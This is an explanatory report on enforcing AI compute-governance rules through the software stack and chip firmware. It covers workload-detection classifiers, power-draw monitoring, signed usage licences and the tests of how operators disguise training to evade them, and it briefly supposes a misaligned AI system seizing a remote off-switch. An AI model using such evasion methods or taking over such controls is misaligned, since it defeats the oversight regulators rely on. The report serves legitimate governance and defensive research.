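# Software frameworks, compilers and drivers as enforcement points for AI safety rules

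## What software runs between an AI model and the chip?

A stored AI model is a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions. To run the model, a computer multiplies these numbers by others that represent a user's text or image, and specialised chips do nearly all of that arithmetic. Model developers rarely write the chip's instructions themselves. They write a few lines of code in a framework, a toolkit such as PyTorch or Google's JAX. Other programs translate that code into instructions and send them to the chip, and together with the framework they make up the software stack.

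Interest in enforcing safety rules through the software stack grew out of a wider debate about governing computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large AI projects need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power, suppliers can withhold chips, operations are easy to count, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. The possible measures they list include monitoring what chips are used for and enforcing limits remotely through the hardware. New chips take years to design and install, but those already in service depend on software that a few suppliers write and regularly update. This makes software an attractive enforcement point, meaning a place in the stack where a program can check a rule and record or block a violation.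 However, the operator, whoever controls the machines, can usually replace the software.

### Open source, signing and the root of trust

How easily an operator can replace a program depends on two things that people often confuse. One is whether the source code, the text that programmers write, is public. Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read the code, change it and share the result. Suppliers of closed software ship only the machine instructions, which outsiders can run or delete, but reading and editing them takes a lot of work.

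The other is signing, in which a supplier computes a short fingerprint of a program, called a hash, and signs it with a private key that only the supplier holds. A device with a trusted copy of the matching public key can then confirm that the program came from that supplier and that nobody has altered it since. Signing only protects the device if something checks the signature and refuses to run a program that fails. An attacker might have tampered with that checker, so something else has to check it first. This chain of checks starts at a root of trust, a key or circuit in the chip that every later check relies on.

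For a safety rule, whether a device requires signed software usually matters more than whether the code is public. A supplier can publish its code but build devices that accept only the version it has signed. If no signature is required, an operator can remove a closed program even without being able to read its code.

### One multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

The table gives the layers for a typical Nvidia machine running Linux, from the top down.

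| Layer | Example | Who makes it | Source code | Must it be signed to run? | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | vLLM | Open-source contributors | Open | No | Operator |
| Framework | PyTorch | Open-source contributors, many of them at large firms | Open | No | Operator |
| Compiler | TorchInductor, Triton | PyTorch contributors, OpenAI | Open | No | Operator |
| Library | cuBLAS | Nvidia | Closed | No | Operator, with other code |
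| Driver, user part | CUDA driver library | Nvidia | Closed | No | In practice, Nvidia |
| Driver, operating-system part | Nvidia kernel modules | Nvidia | Open | Only if the machine's owner demands it | Operator |
| Firmware | GPU management firmware | Nvidia | Closed | Yes | Nvidia |
| Chip | H100 | Nvidia designs, TSMC manufactures | Closed design | Does not apply | Nobody, short of new hardware |

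A developer using PyTorch can multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, by writing `torch.matmul(A, B)`. In a chatbot, the call would start in a serving program such as vLLM, which queues users' requests and feeds them to the model. PyTorch checks the call, and a component called the dispatcher picks an implementation to suit the device and number format. Mochi Lab's course notes, *From Silicon to PyTorch*, trace the call from this point down to the circuits. Meta's researchers created PyTorch in 2016, and the PyTorch Foundation (2026) now looks after both PyTorch and vLLM under what the foundation describes as neutral governance. Anyone can download PyTorch's code, rewrite the dispatcher and run the modified version.

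PyTorch ordinarily sends the multiplication straight to a ready-made routine. If the developer has switched on `torch.compile`, PyTorch first captures the sequence of operations and passes it to a compiler, TorchInductor, which writes new routines for the particular chip. For Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, TorchInductor builds on Triton, an open-source compiler from OpenAI, according to PyTorch's documentation. At first, TorchInductor generated nearly all its routines from scratch but left matrix multiplication to existing library code, a developer explained in *TorchInductor*, a post on the compiler's early design. On Nvidia chips, a closed-source Nvidia tool still turns Triton's output into the final machine instructions. Google's own chips, the TPUs, use a separate compiler called XLA.

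The ready-made routine is in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for this kind of arithmetic. cuBLAS contains many versions of the same multiplication and selects one to fit the size of the matrices. It is part of CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform of programming tools, libraries and runtime software. PyTorch calls cuBLAS by default on Nvidia chips, but it has a setting for choosing a related library, cuBLASLt. The AMD version of PyTorch calls AMD's equivalents. An operator who distrusted both Nvidia libraries could use other code, though it would probably be slower.

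The routine then needs a driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip. Nvidia's driver has a closed-source part that runs alongside ordinary programs and a set of kernel modules, which run inside Linux with full privileges and set up the chip's memory. Nvidia first published a set of these modules as open source in May 2022, and advanced users can follow its driver documentation to build them from source. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors work only with the open version. A machine's owner can configure Linux to reject unsigned modules, but the owner also decides whose signatures it accepts.

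Only part of Nvidia's driver is open, and the closed part is the same whichever modules the operator installs. An operator can alter the published modules, but writing an independent driver is much more work, and CUDA might not run on it. In a developer forum thread, *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, Nvidia said that its closed software, including CUDA, could not then run on nouveau, the driver that Linux volunteers maintain. The published code also does less than its predecessor did. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* reports that Hector Martin, an Asahi Linux developer, pointed out that Nvidia had moved most of the old driver into firmware before opening the rest.

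Firmware is software that the device itself stores or loads, and here the operator's freedom ends. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips (the H100 is a Hopper), a small security processor starts as soon as the power comes on. It runs from read-only memory that nobody can rewrite, and it does not depend on the computer's main processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out the sequence:

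1. The driver waits until the security processor has finished its own start-up.
2. The driver sends it a message with the location of a first piece of firmware, a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts that firmware.
4. That firmware authenticates and loads the main management firmware, which runs the chip from then on.

Older chips also verify their firmware, but in more steps. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which covers the Ampere generation and earlier, describes code in read-only memory that verifies one highly privileged program, which then verifies the rest. In both designs the driver delivers the firmware but doesn't control whether the chip accepts it, so an operator who rewrites the driver still can't get altered firmware past the check. The security processor on the newer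 chips also gives access to switches that software can change without new firmware, including those for error correction and confidential computing (a mode that shields a customer's data from the machine's owner).

The chip now has a routine, two matrices in its memory and a command to start, and circuits called tensor cores multiply the matrices. The chain of signatures authenticates the firmware but does not cover the multiplication itself. The firmware does not check whether the routine it helps run is part of a weather forecast or the training of a dangerous model. A safety rule would have to add that check.

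### How concentrated each layer is

A rule in software reaches only the machines that run the software. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Chip design is less concentrated, though Nvidia has a strong lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, put Nvidia's chips at over 60% of the world's AI computing power in estimates dated January 2026, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put the share at about three-fifths on 13 November 2026.

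These shares are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into an equivalent number of H100s based on its advertised peak speed, and it counts only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For most individual chips, the high end of its range is about twice the low end.

Nvidia's lead looks far bigger in research papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), whose publisher belongs to an investment firm, projects that Nvidia will account for 44,715 of 49,339 mentions of AI chips in this year's papers, or about 91%, based on counts up to 1 June. But papers are a poor guide to what large companies run in private. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, mostly in its own TPUs, which don't use Nvidia's software stack.

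The lower figure is therefore the one to plan with, and it may fall at the leading labs. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts of computing capacity in OpenAI's disclosed contracts, 16 of them for chips from suppliers other than Nvidia. For Anthropic, it is 5 gigawatts out of 6. Much of this capacity has not been built yet. If it is, a rule enforced only in Nvidia's software would miss much of the computing at two of the labs that regulators care most about.

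The figures for frameworks are older and less reliable. A Meta post, copied on Longterm Wiki, cites PyTorch's own review of 2024 as reporting that 63% of "training models" and 70% of AI research implementations use PyTorch. IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026) puts Google's TensorFlow six points ahead of PyTorch in one vote, though respondents named PyTorch the leader in innovation. The poll measured opinions of brands, which are weak evidence of what people run. PyTorch is very likely still the most common choice in research, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

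At the bottom of the stack, Nvidia supplies all of the management firmware on its chips, and the signature check blocks firmware from anyone else. PyTorch, near the top, keeps its large share only if users continue to choose it and a few companies continue to pay for it. Its automated testing costs more than $1.5 million a month, according to the PyTorch Foundation, with Meta and Amazon's cloud business contributing the most. Users who disliked a rule in PyTorch could keep a private copy without it, known as a fork.

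### What a rule might require

Proposals for the stack use three kinds of rule. A logging rule requires a record of which program ran, on how many chips, and for how long. A usage limit stops or slows work beyond an allowance. For example, a chip might do a fixed number of operations and then wait for permission to do more. Workload attestation requires proof of what ran, in a form that an outsider can check. It goes further than ordinary attestation, in which a device signs a report of the firmware or software it is running. A list of firmware versions would not show a regulator whether a cluster spent March answering customers' questions or training a new model.

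Frameworks, compilers and drivers can each be used for monitoring, verification or enforcement, and a proposal that provides one of these functions does not automatically provide the others. In European lorries, a tachograph monitors how long the driver has been at the wheel. Its seals allow verification, because they let an inspector trust the record even if the haulage firm would like to falsify it. A speed limiter is enforcement, because it prevents the lorry from going faster. A log that PyTorch writes to the operator's own disk is like a tachograph without seals. It is useful to an honest firm, but others can trust it only as far as they trust the firm.

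If a log is trustworthy, a court or an export-control agency can use it to enforce the rules outside software, through fines or a ban on further sales. Sastry and colleagues define enforcement broadly enough to include this, as the ability to ensure compliance with AI regulations and standards, and they treat visibility into what developers are doing as a separate capacity. A usage limit that blocks work automatically acts faster than a court, but it can mistakenly block legitimate users just as quickly.

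*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying computing workloads and enforcing usage restrictions among its open problems, and does not claim that solutions are feasible. It also warns that tools for monitoring advanced chips could be used to spy on people who use the chips for legitimate purposes.

### Three operators

Whether a rule works depends heavily on who is trying to get round it. Three imagined operators cover most of the range.

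The first is a firm that wants to comply. It may have promised a regulator to report large training runs, and it would be embarrassed to miss one. Its problems are mistakes, such as an engineer turning off a log to save disk space or two departments counting the same chips differently. Almost any layer will work for this firm, even an open framework it could edit in an afternoon, because it doesn't want to get around the rules. It needs a tool that is accurate and cheap to run.

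The next case is a firm that would evade a rule if doing so were easy enough. Its staff can read and change open-source code, but it weighs the gain from evasion against their time, any loss of speed or supplier support, and the risk that an employee will disclose it. A rule can hold this firm if evasion is more burdensome than compliance, and a control in a closed or signed layer can add to that burden in a way that a line of PyTorch code cannot.

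Software rules are hardest to enforce against a state that has its own engineers and physical possession of the chips. It can rewrite every layer that does not need a signature, keep its machines off the internet, decline updates and ignore the supplier's licence terms. It can also attack the chip physically in its laboratories, which threatens even the root of trust. It may also stop using the controlled chips. Sastry and colleagues call this decoupling and include it among the risks of governing computing power, and Huawei already makes AI chips in volume. A software rule aimed at a state is best judged by how much delay or expense it adds and whether others can detect tampering.

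Companies often run their AI models on hardware that another company operates. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Many developers rent from them or from neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The customer can generally change the framework and its own model code, while the provider controls the building, the power and usually the firmware. Some contracts give the customer control of the whole machine, including the driver. A developer that would cheat on its own hardware may be renting from a firm with every reason to comply, so a rule that would fail if the developer owned the hardware might still work.

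## What can each layer of software see?

A cloud company that wants to report its customers' large training runs must first recognise them. The most useful information for this is near the top of the software stack. A training script written in PyTorch contains the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and can record how much text the model has processed. In lower layers, the same work appears as routines, memory transfers and power use. The upper layers are also the easiest for an operator to replace, so their records are the easiest to falsify.

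Some proposals address this trade-off by protecting the informative records, usually with signed evidence of what a machine is running (covered in a later section). Most of the experiments below instead try to infer what a chip is doing from measurements that are harder to fake.

### What information survives on the way down

In training, a model makes a prediction (the forward pass), software works out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and an optimiser adjusts the parameters. Inference, which means running a finished model, needs only the forward pass. Code in the framework can easily distinguish training from inference by checking for a backward pass. When the framework reaches `torch.matmul(A, B)`, it also has access to the names of the model's parts and the source of the data.

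A compiler such as TorchInductor receives the sequence of operations, often including the backward pass, but it doesn't need the dataset's name. The library below it, cuBLAS, receives little more than the matrices' dimensions and number format. The dimensions are enough to count the arithmetic, since multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes about 2 × M × N × K operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. But this information isn't enough to identify the model, because unrelated programs can call cuBLAS with the same dimensions.

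The driver handles processes, blocks of memory and compiled routines waiting to run. It can also read the chip's power draw, temperature and clock speed. The firmware manages those physical conditions directly and has even less information about why the chip is busy.

The serving program sees the most, since it handles users' requests as readable text. A rule enforced there could depend on what people ask a model to do, but this would clearly intrude on their privacy. Even collecting much less sensitive usage data has caused disputes in open-source projects, as a later section describes.

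A provider's access to information about a rented chip also depends on its contract with the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers already collect, partly by interviewing six of them. All providers keep billing records of which chips a customer rented and for how long, and these are hard for the customer to alter. Providers also track power use and network traffic across their clusters to keep the machines working properly, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. They typically design their services so that they can't inspect the customer's code, data or training settings.

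### One training run in three sets of records

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations for training. A general-purpose model above it can count as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two ways to estimate the total, C:

- From the model: C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. This works for ordinary large language models. For each parameter and token, the forward pass takes about two operations and the backward pass about four.
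- From the hardware: C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 37% below the threshold. The European Commission's examples use a peak speed of 989 teraflops (trillion operations a second) for an H100. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or about 18 days on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

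No single layer is certain to hold all these numbers.

| Quantity | Framework and training script | Driver | Cloud billing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | No | No |
| 15 trillion tokens | Yes | No | No |
| 10,000 chips | Yes | Only those in its own machine | Yes |
| 18 days | Yes | Yes | Yes, as time rented |
| 989 teraflops | From the chip's specification | From the chip's specification | From the chip's specification |
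| 40% utilisation | Can calculate it | Only roughly, without detailed counters | No |

The billing system is the hardest of the three for a customer to falsify, but it can't show whether this run crossed the threshold. If the chips had worked at full speed throughout, 4.4 million chip-hours would amount to 1.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. The provider has to guess the actual utilisation, and any figure above 63% would put the run over the threshold. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples, which would give 7.9 × 10^24 operations. It also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, and a total 30% higher would just reach the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest using such "theoretical" estimates to pick out the few customers to examine more closely, and adding measurements from the machines where a provider has them.

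A driver could supply some of those measurements, but only for its own machine. If each server holds eight chips, this job runs on 1,250 servers, and someone would have to collect and add up every driver's record of about 3,500 chip-hours. The driver's standard utilisation figure is also a poor substitute for the 40% in the formula. It measures the share of time the chip was running any routine at all, so it can be close to 100% on a chip doing far less arithmetic than it could.

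The training script has the exact parameter and token counts, if the operator hasn't altered the logging. Even an accurate log may omit work that counts under the law. When a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't public, the European Commission includes the operations another model used to generate it, even for text the developer discarded. That work could have happened months earlier, on other machines, in a serving program. At two operations per parameter per token, generating 4.6 trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model would add enough operations to bring the example up to the threshold. A counter on the chip, by contrast, could overcount. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory, and the chip would count the repeats, though the European Commission lets developers leave them out.

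Splitting the job between providers makes each provider's records less useful. If two providers each did half the work, each would bill for 2.2 million chip-hours. Even assuming 100% utilisation, each would calculate 7.9 × 10^24 operations, and neither would have grounds to report the customer. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, where criminals split a large payment so that each part stays below the amount that banks must report. They recommend that providers track how fast a customer could be computing as well as the running total, because a high rate can reveal a customer who is running only part of a large job with that provider. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which may show that machines elsewhere were involved. If these signs don't reveal the split, somebody has to combine the two providers' records, which works only if both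 have correctly identified the customer.

Splitting one training run across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs.

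### How well can software recognise training?

A customer with 10,000 chips may be training a model or using one to answer millions of users' questions. To tell which, a provider can train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which measurements go with each kind of work.

Heim and colleagues took the often-quoted figure of 95% accuracy from research on more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT. Ansari describes it as the accuracy of identifying AI training, but according to Heim and colleagues the classifiers were distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, which is a different task. They also doubted that such results would carry over to commercial clouds, because the researchers had mostly created the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups. A 5% error rate might also be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer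 to a regulator.

Nobody in that research was trying to fool the classifier either. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Workload classification gets the top rating for clouds with cooperative customers. The rating drops to "near-term" for customers who disguise their work, because in April 2026 Ansari found no systematic test of how well classifiers handle deliberate evasion.

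*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presented such a test two months later. Once a second, the test reads nine measurements that Nvidia's driver software provides on every recent chip, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. None of these exposes the customer's data or model. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the chip, whereas an earlier system that relied on a detailed profiling tool increased running time by at least 1,200%. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining, on nine Nvidia chip models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200.

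The classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model. After learning from eight of the nine chip models, it scored at least 99.4% on undisguised work on the ninth. Its accuracy on unfamiliar hardware matters because a regulator could not collect new examples every time Nvidia released a chip.

The classifier that scored 98.2% has a false-alarm rate of about 3%, which could be a serious problem in a busy cloud. Suppose a provider runs 100 training jobs and 10,000 others. If the error rates held for whole jobs, the classifier would flag 99 of the training jobs and about 306 of the others, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The provider could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more training jobs. It could also use its billing records to ignore small jobs, which would remove most of the false alarms before anyone had to investigate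 them. The provider needs those records anyway to find the runs that a threshold covers, because the classifier detects training of any size.

Rahman and Tajdari tested deliberate evasion over five rounds of devising ways to disguise training, retraining the classifier on the results and looking for new weaknesses. The fairest measure of the outcome is the classifier's accuracy on a family of disguises left out of its training data. This averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% if the average includes attacks designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Those informed attacks were by far the hardest to catch. At first, some got past the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining, it caught 43–87% of previously unseen attacks of this type.

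Disguises worked far less well when training ran on several chips. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of these cases, partly because chips that train a model together exchange data in distinctive patterns. This result is more relevant to a threshold like the EU's because large models need thousands of chips, although the biggest machine in the study had only eight. Energy use should also make large-scale training harder to disguise. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so for the same number of tokens, training uses roughly three times the energy of inference. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't train the model without it.

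Ansari warns that a classifier that distinguishes training from inference depends on the two leaving different traces, and that these traces may become more alike. Some training already includes long stretches in which the model generates text between updates.

### Whether anyone can trust the counters

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the readings are genuine. This is often reasonable for rented chips, because the provider usually controls the operating system and can take the readings itself. But a company that owns its machines could send a regulator invented numbers or a recording of harmless work, and improving the classifier would not solve this problem.

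Rahman and Tajdari accept this and add that a regulator would also need a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with, a signature on the readings as they leave the chip, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved version. All three depend on hardware or signed firmware. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, gathers telemetry from chips already in use. A later section covers how well its readings are protected.

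An H100 already has more detailed counters, which can track its arithmetic operations, its memory accesses and the data it exchanges with other chips. These would supply the utilisation figure missing from the worked example. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter on the chip, but also the weakest against an operator trying to cheat, because Nvidia made them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation in the near term, where providers cooperate, and use purpose-built hardware for international agreements. That hardware doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be included in enough chips.

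In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tried to detect GPU use without relying on trusted counters, arguing that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings, even on an H100. In their scheme, an outside party sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which should arrive late if the chip is busy with other work.

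They use four kinds of puzzle, each of which tests a different part of the chip:

- a search that thousands of small processing units can share;
- a calculation whose steps have to run one after another;
- large matrix multiplications, which occupy the tensor cores;
- a test of whether data is in the chip's own fast memory, because fetching it from elsewhere takes longer.

Every puzzle contains fresh random values so that the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. The outside party averages the response times over many rounds and checks whether the average is below a set limit. Monfared and colleagues found that the delays revealed useful patterns of activity, including when a chip was also running a language model, but they describe the measurements as rough indicators, not proof. A late answer shows that the chip was doing something else, but not whether it was training, inference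 or a video game. The puzzles also use power and chip time, so an operator would probably accept them only occasionally or under legal pressure.

### Measuring electricity from outside

An inspector can bypass the operator's software by measuring a chip's power use. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did about as well with nine measurements from the driver.

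Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only from the other three, and it detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. For the hardest disguise, it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the optimiser updates the model raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also made training 28–69% slower.

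These classifiers still have to learn from examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that learns from declared work instead. The operator declares what a chip will do, the inspector records the chip's supply current while it does that work, and software then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson reported 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day-long test, it also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

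It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. With so little inference observed, the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

The reference recording is the weak point. If the inspector leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly when that work runs, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. An operator who contaminates the recording can make the monitor miss hidden training while it appears to work normally. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly check that the monitor still reacts to known training. An alarm would also need investigation, since the monitor reacts to any undeclared work, not only training.

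Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. The run in the worked example would use 10,000 chips and a model 400 times larger. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts continuously, which alone doesn't distinguish it from other large power consumers. The traffic between its chips stays on an internal network that outsiders can't observe.

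A meter on the building's power supply could detect training from the timing of the power draw as well as the amount. Chips that train a model together tend to alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that takes only two readings a second.

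Only one of the eight disguises they also tried defeated the method. At its strongest, this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, an operator using the disguise needed 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging for a cheap meter, but the power data was simulated. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

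Electricity use is a much worse guide to how much computation took place, which is what a threshold of 10^25 operations depends on. The energy a chip uses is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus an overhead for idling and cooling. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips in which the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. The same amount of electricity could therefore support very different amounts of computation.

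They calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format over the same period, even if the inspector knew that the declared work had really run. This is a cautious upper limit that real schedules may not reach, but one schedule they constructed hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 times capacity when they gave the inspector the most extra powers, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions. Rerunning it requires the operator's code, data and settings, which come from the top of the stack.

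## Could an update limit how much a chip may be used?

Limiting how much a chip is used takes far less information than working out what it is doing. The chip only has to count its own work, whatever that work is, and stop when it reaches an allowance. If firmware can do the counting and the stopping, a manufacturer could send the limit as an update to chips already running in data centres.

### Why not wait for new chips?

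*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that purpose-built hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) roughly estimates that a firmware version would take three months for a proof of concept and six for something more robust.

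O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable because manufacturers keep adding chips without any controls. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if a new protection took 18 months to develop, the total would grow 3.5-fold in that time, and unprotected chips sold during those months would supply about 70% of it. If growth continued for another four years, all unprotected chips would supply less than 4% of the total. An update would therefore be most useful in the years before protected chips supply nearly all the computing power.

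Software is also easier to revise than hardware. A manufacturer can correct a mistake in a firmware rule, but a mistake in a circuit lasts as long as the chip. CNAS suggests that governments could change export rules through software updates if secure hardware enforced them.

Sastry and colleagues accept that software is more flexible than hardware, but warn that operators, including malicious ones, can easily modify it. Controls in hardware keep working regardless of who owns the chip. Signed firmware is in between, because the operator can't rewrite it but has to install it first, and few owners would willingly install an update that only restricts them. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of easy access to future chips, and that manufacturers could tie it to the warranty. A state that already has the chips and doesn't expect to buy more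 could ignore these measures.

CNAS therefore proposes introducing the controls in stages. Manufacturers would start with firmware licences on chips bound for countries where smugglers are likely to divert them, as an extra precaution on exports that governments had already planned to allow. The next stage would be chips that show visible signs of tampering, for places that inspectors can visit occasionally. Only later generations would try to prevent tampering altogether. Firmware alone is a reasonable defence only against owners who would spend little on evasion, whom CNAS distinguishes from those who would spend heavily but want to avoid getting caught and those who don't care who finds out.

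### Proposals for the driver and CUDA

Users of the forum LessWrong have suggested putting the check higher up the stack. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, 2023) proposed that Nvidia's data-centre chips should stop working unless they regularly received a signed "green light" from a regulator. The regulator would withhold it from owners who couldn't document where their chips came from or who refused an audit. porby concedes that the scheme would fail against an extremely capable opponent. It is aimed at large companies in countries where such companies mostly obey the law, and its main benefit would be to prevent accidental violations.

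The proposal works only if the chip refuses any driver without an approved signature, because an operator can rebuild the published part of Nvidia's driver, as the first section explained. porby recognised this and asked for hardware authentication, which moves the real control from the driver to the firmware or the chip.

One commenter objected that a chip that has to contact a regulator would be useless on isolated networks, which often hold classified or sensitive data. Others offered a fairly simple solution: the regulator can sign a small file that names the chip and the permitted period, and someone can carry the file in. The first commenter also raised a harder objection, that whoever authorizes the chips could shut down any critical infrastructure that depends on them. Sastry and colleagues similarly worry that criminals or even a misaligned AI system could take over a remote off-switch.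 Ansari expects many states to reject such a switch for political reasons, since it would give a single authority power over their computing.

A later post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that CUDA check the model itself. A chip would not load a model without a safety certificate, much as a browser warns users about a website that lacks a valid certificate. New chips tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so anyone who wanted the fastest hardware would have to accept the check.

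The post acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test of whether a model is safe, so there is no obvious basis for a certificate. As a fallback, it proposes certifying only models that are exactly as their developers released them, which would block altered versions with the safeguards removed. But this would also block researchers and hobbyists who adapt models for harmless purposes, unless the rule covered only the most capable models. The post also notes that Nvidia would have little reason to turn away customers, and that the driver would first have to recognise that some of the blocks of memory it handles contained a model.

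A commenter replied that it would be better to build the check into Nvidia's chips, as Apple does to stop its devices from running software it hasn't signed. Both discussions moved from the driver and CUDA to the hardware.

### A usage licence, step by step

Petrie's 2024 paper gives the most detailed public design for a usage limit that an update could add. It builds on "offline licensing", an idea from CNAS and the research organisation RAND. Each usage licence is a small file that lists the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the one chip it is for, and a serial number. (A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that synchronises a chip's circuits.) The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration.

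The chip then works as follows:

1. It starts up and verifies its firmware in the usual way.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the regulator's signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
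4. If a licence passes, the firmware records its serial number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip can now do any kind of work.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware goes back to step 2.

An owner can store several licences in advance so that the chip moves on to the next one with little interruption. To renew, the owner sends the regulator a list of chip identities, through a website or by email, and gets signed licence files back. The manufacturer could deliver these files from its existing servers, but Petrie thinks the manufacturer shouldn't decide who receives them, because refusing a customer would be bad for its business. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adopts the idea as a "pause button" for AI development, partly because it works at sites with no internet connection.

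The design uses permission that expires because a chip's owner could block an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three co-authors, calls an expiring licence the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. An owner who cuts off communication with the regulator runs out of licences. The paper also suggests requiring signatures from several governments, so that none could approve use alone. If a majority were enough, no single government could block use either.

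### How long should a licence last?

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz (1.7 billion cycles a second) would use it up in about 6.8 days. Each chip would need about 54 licences a year, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 540,000.

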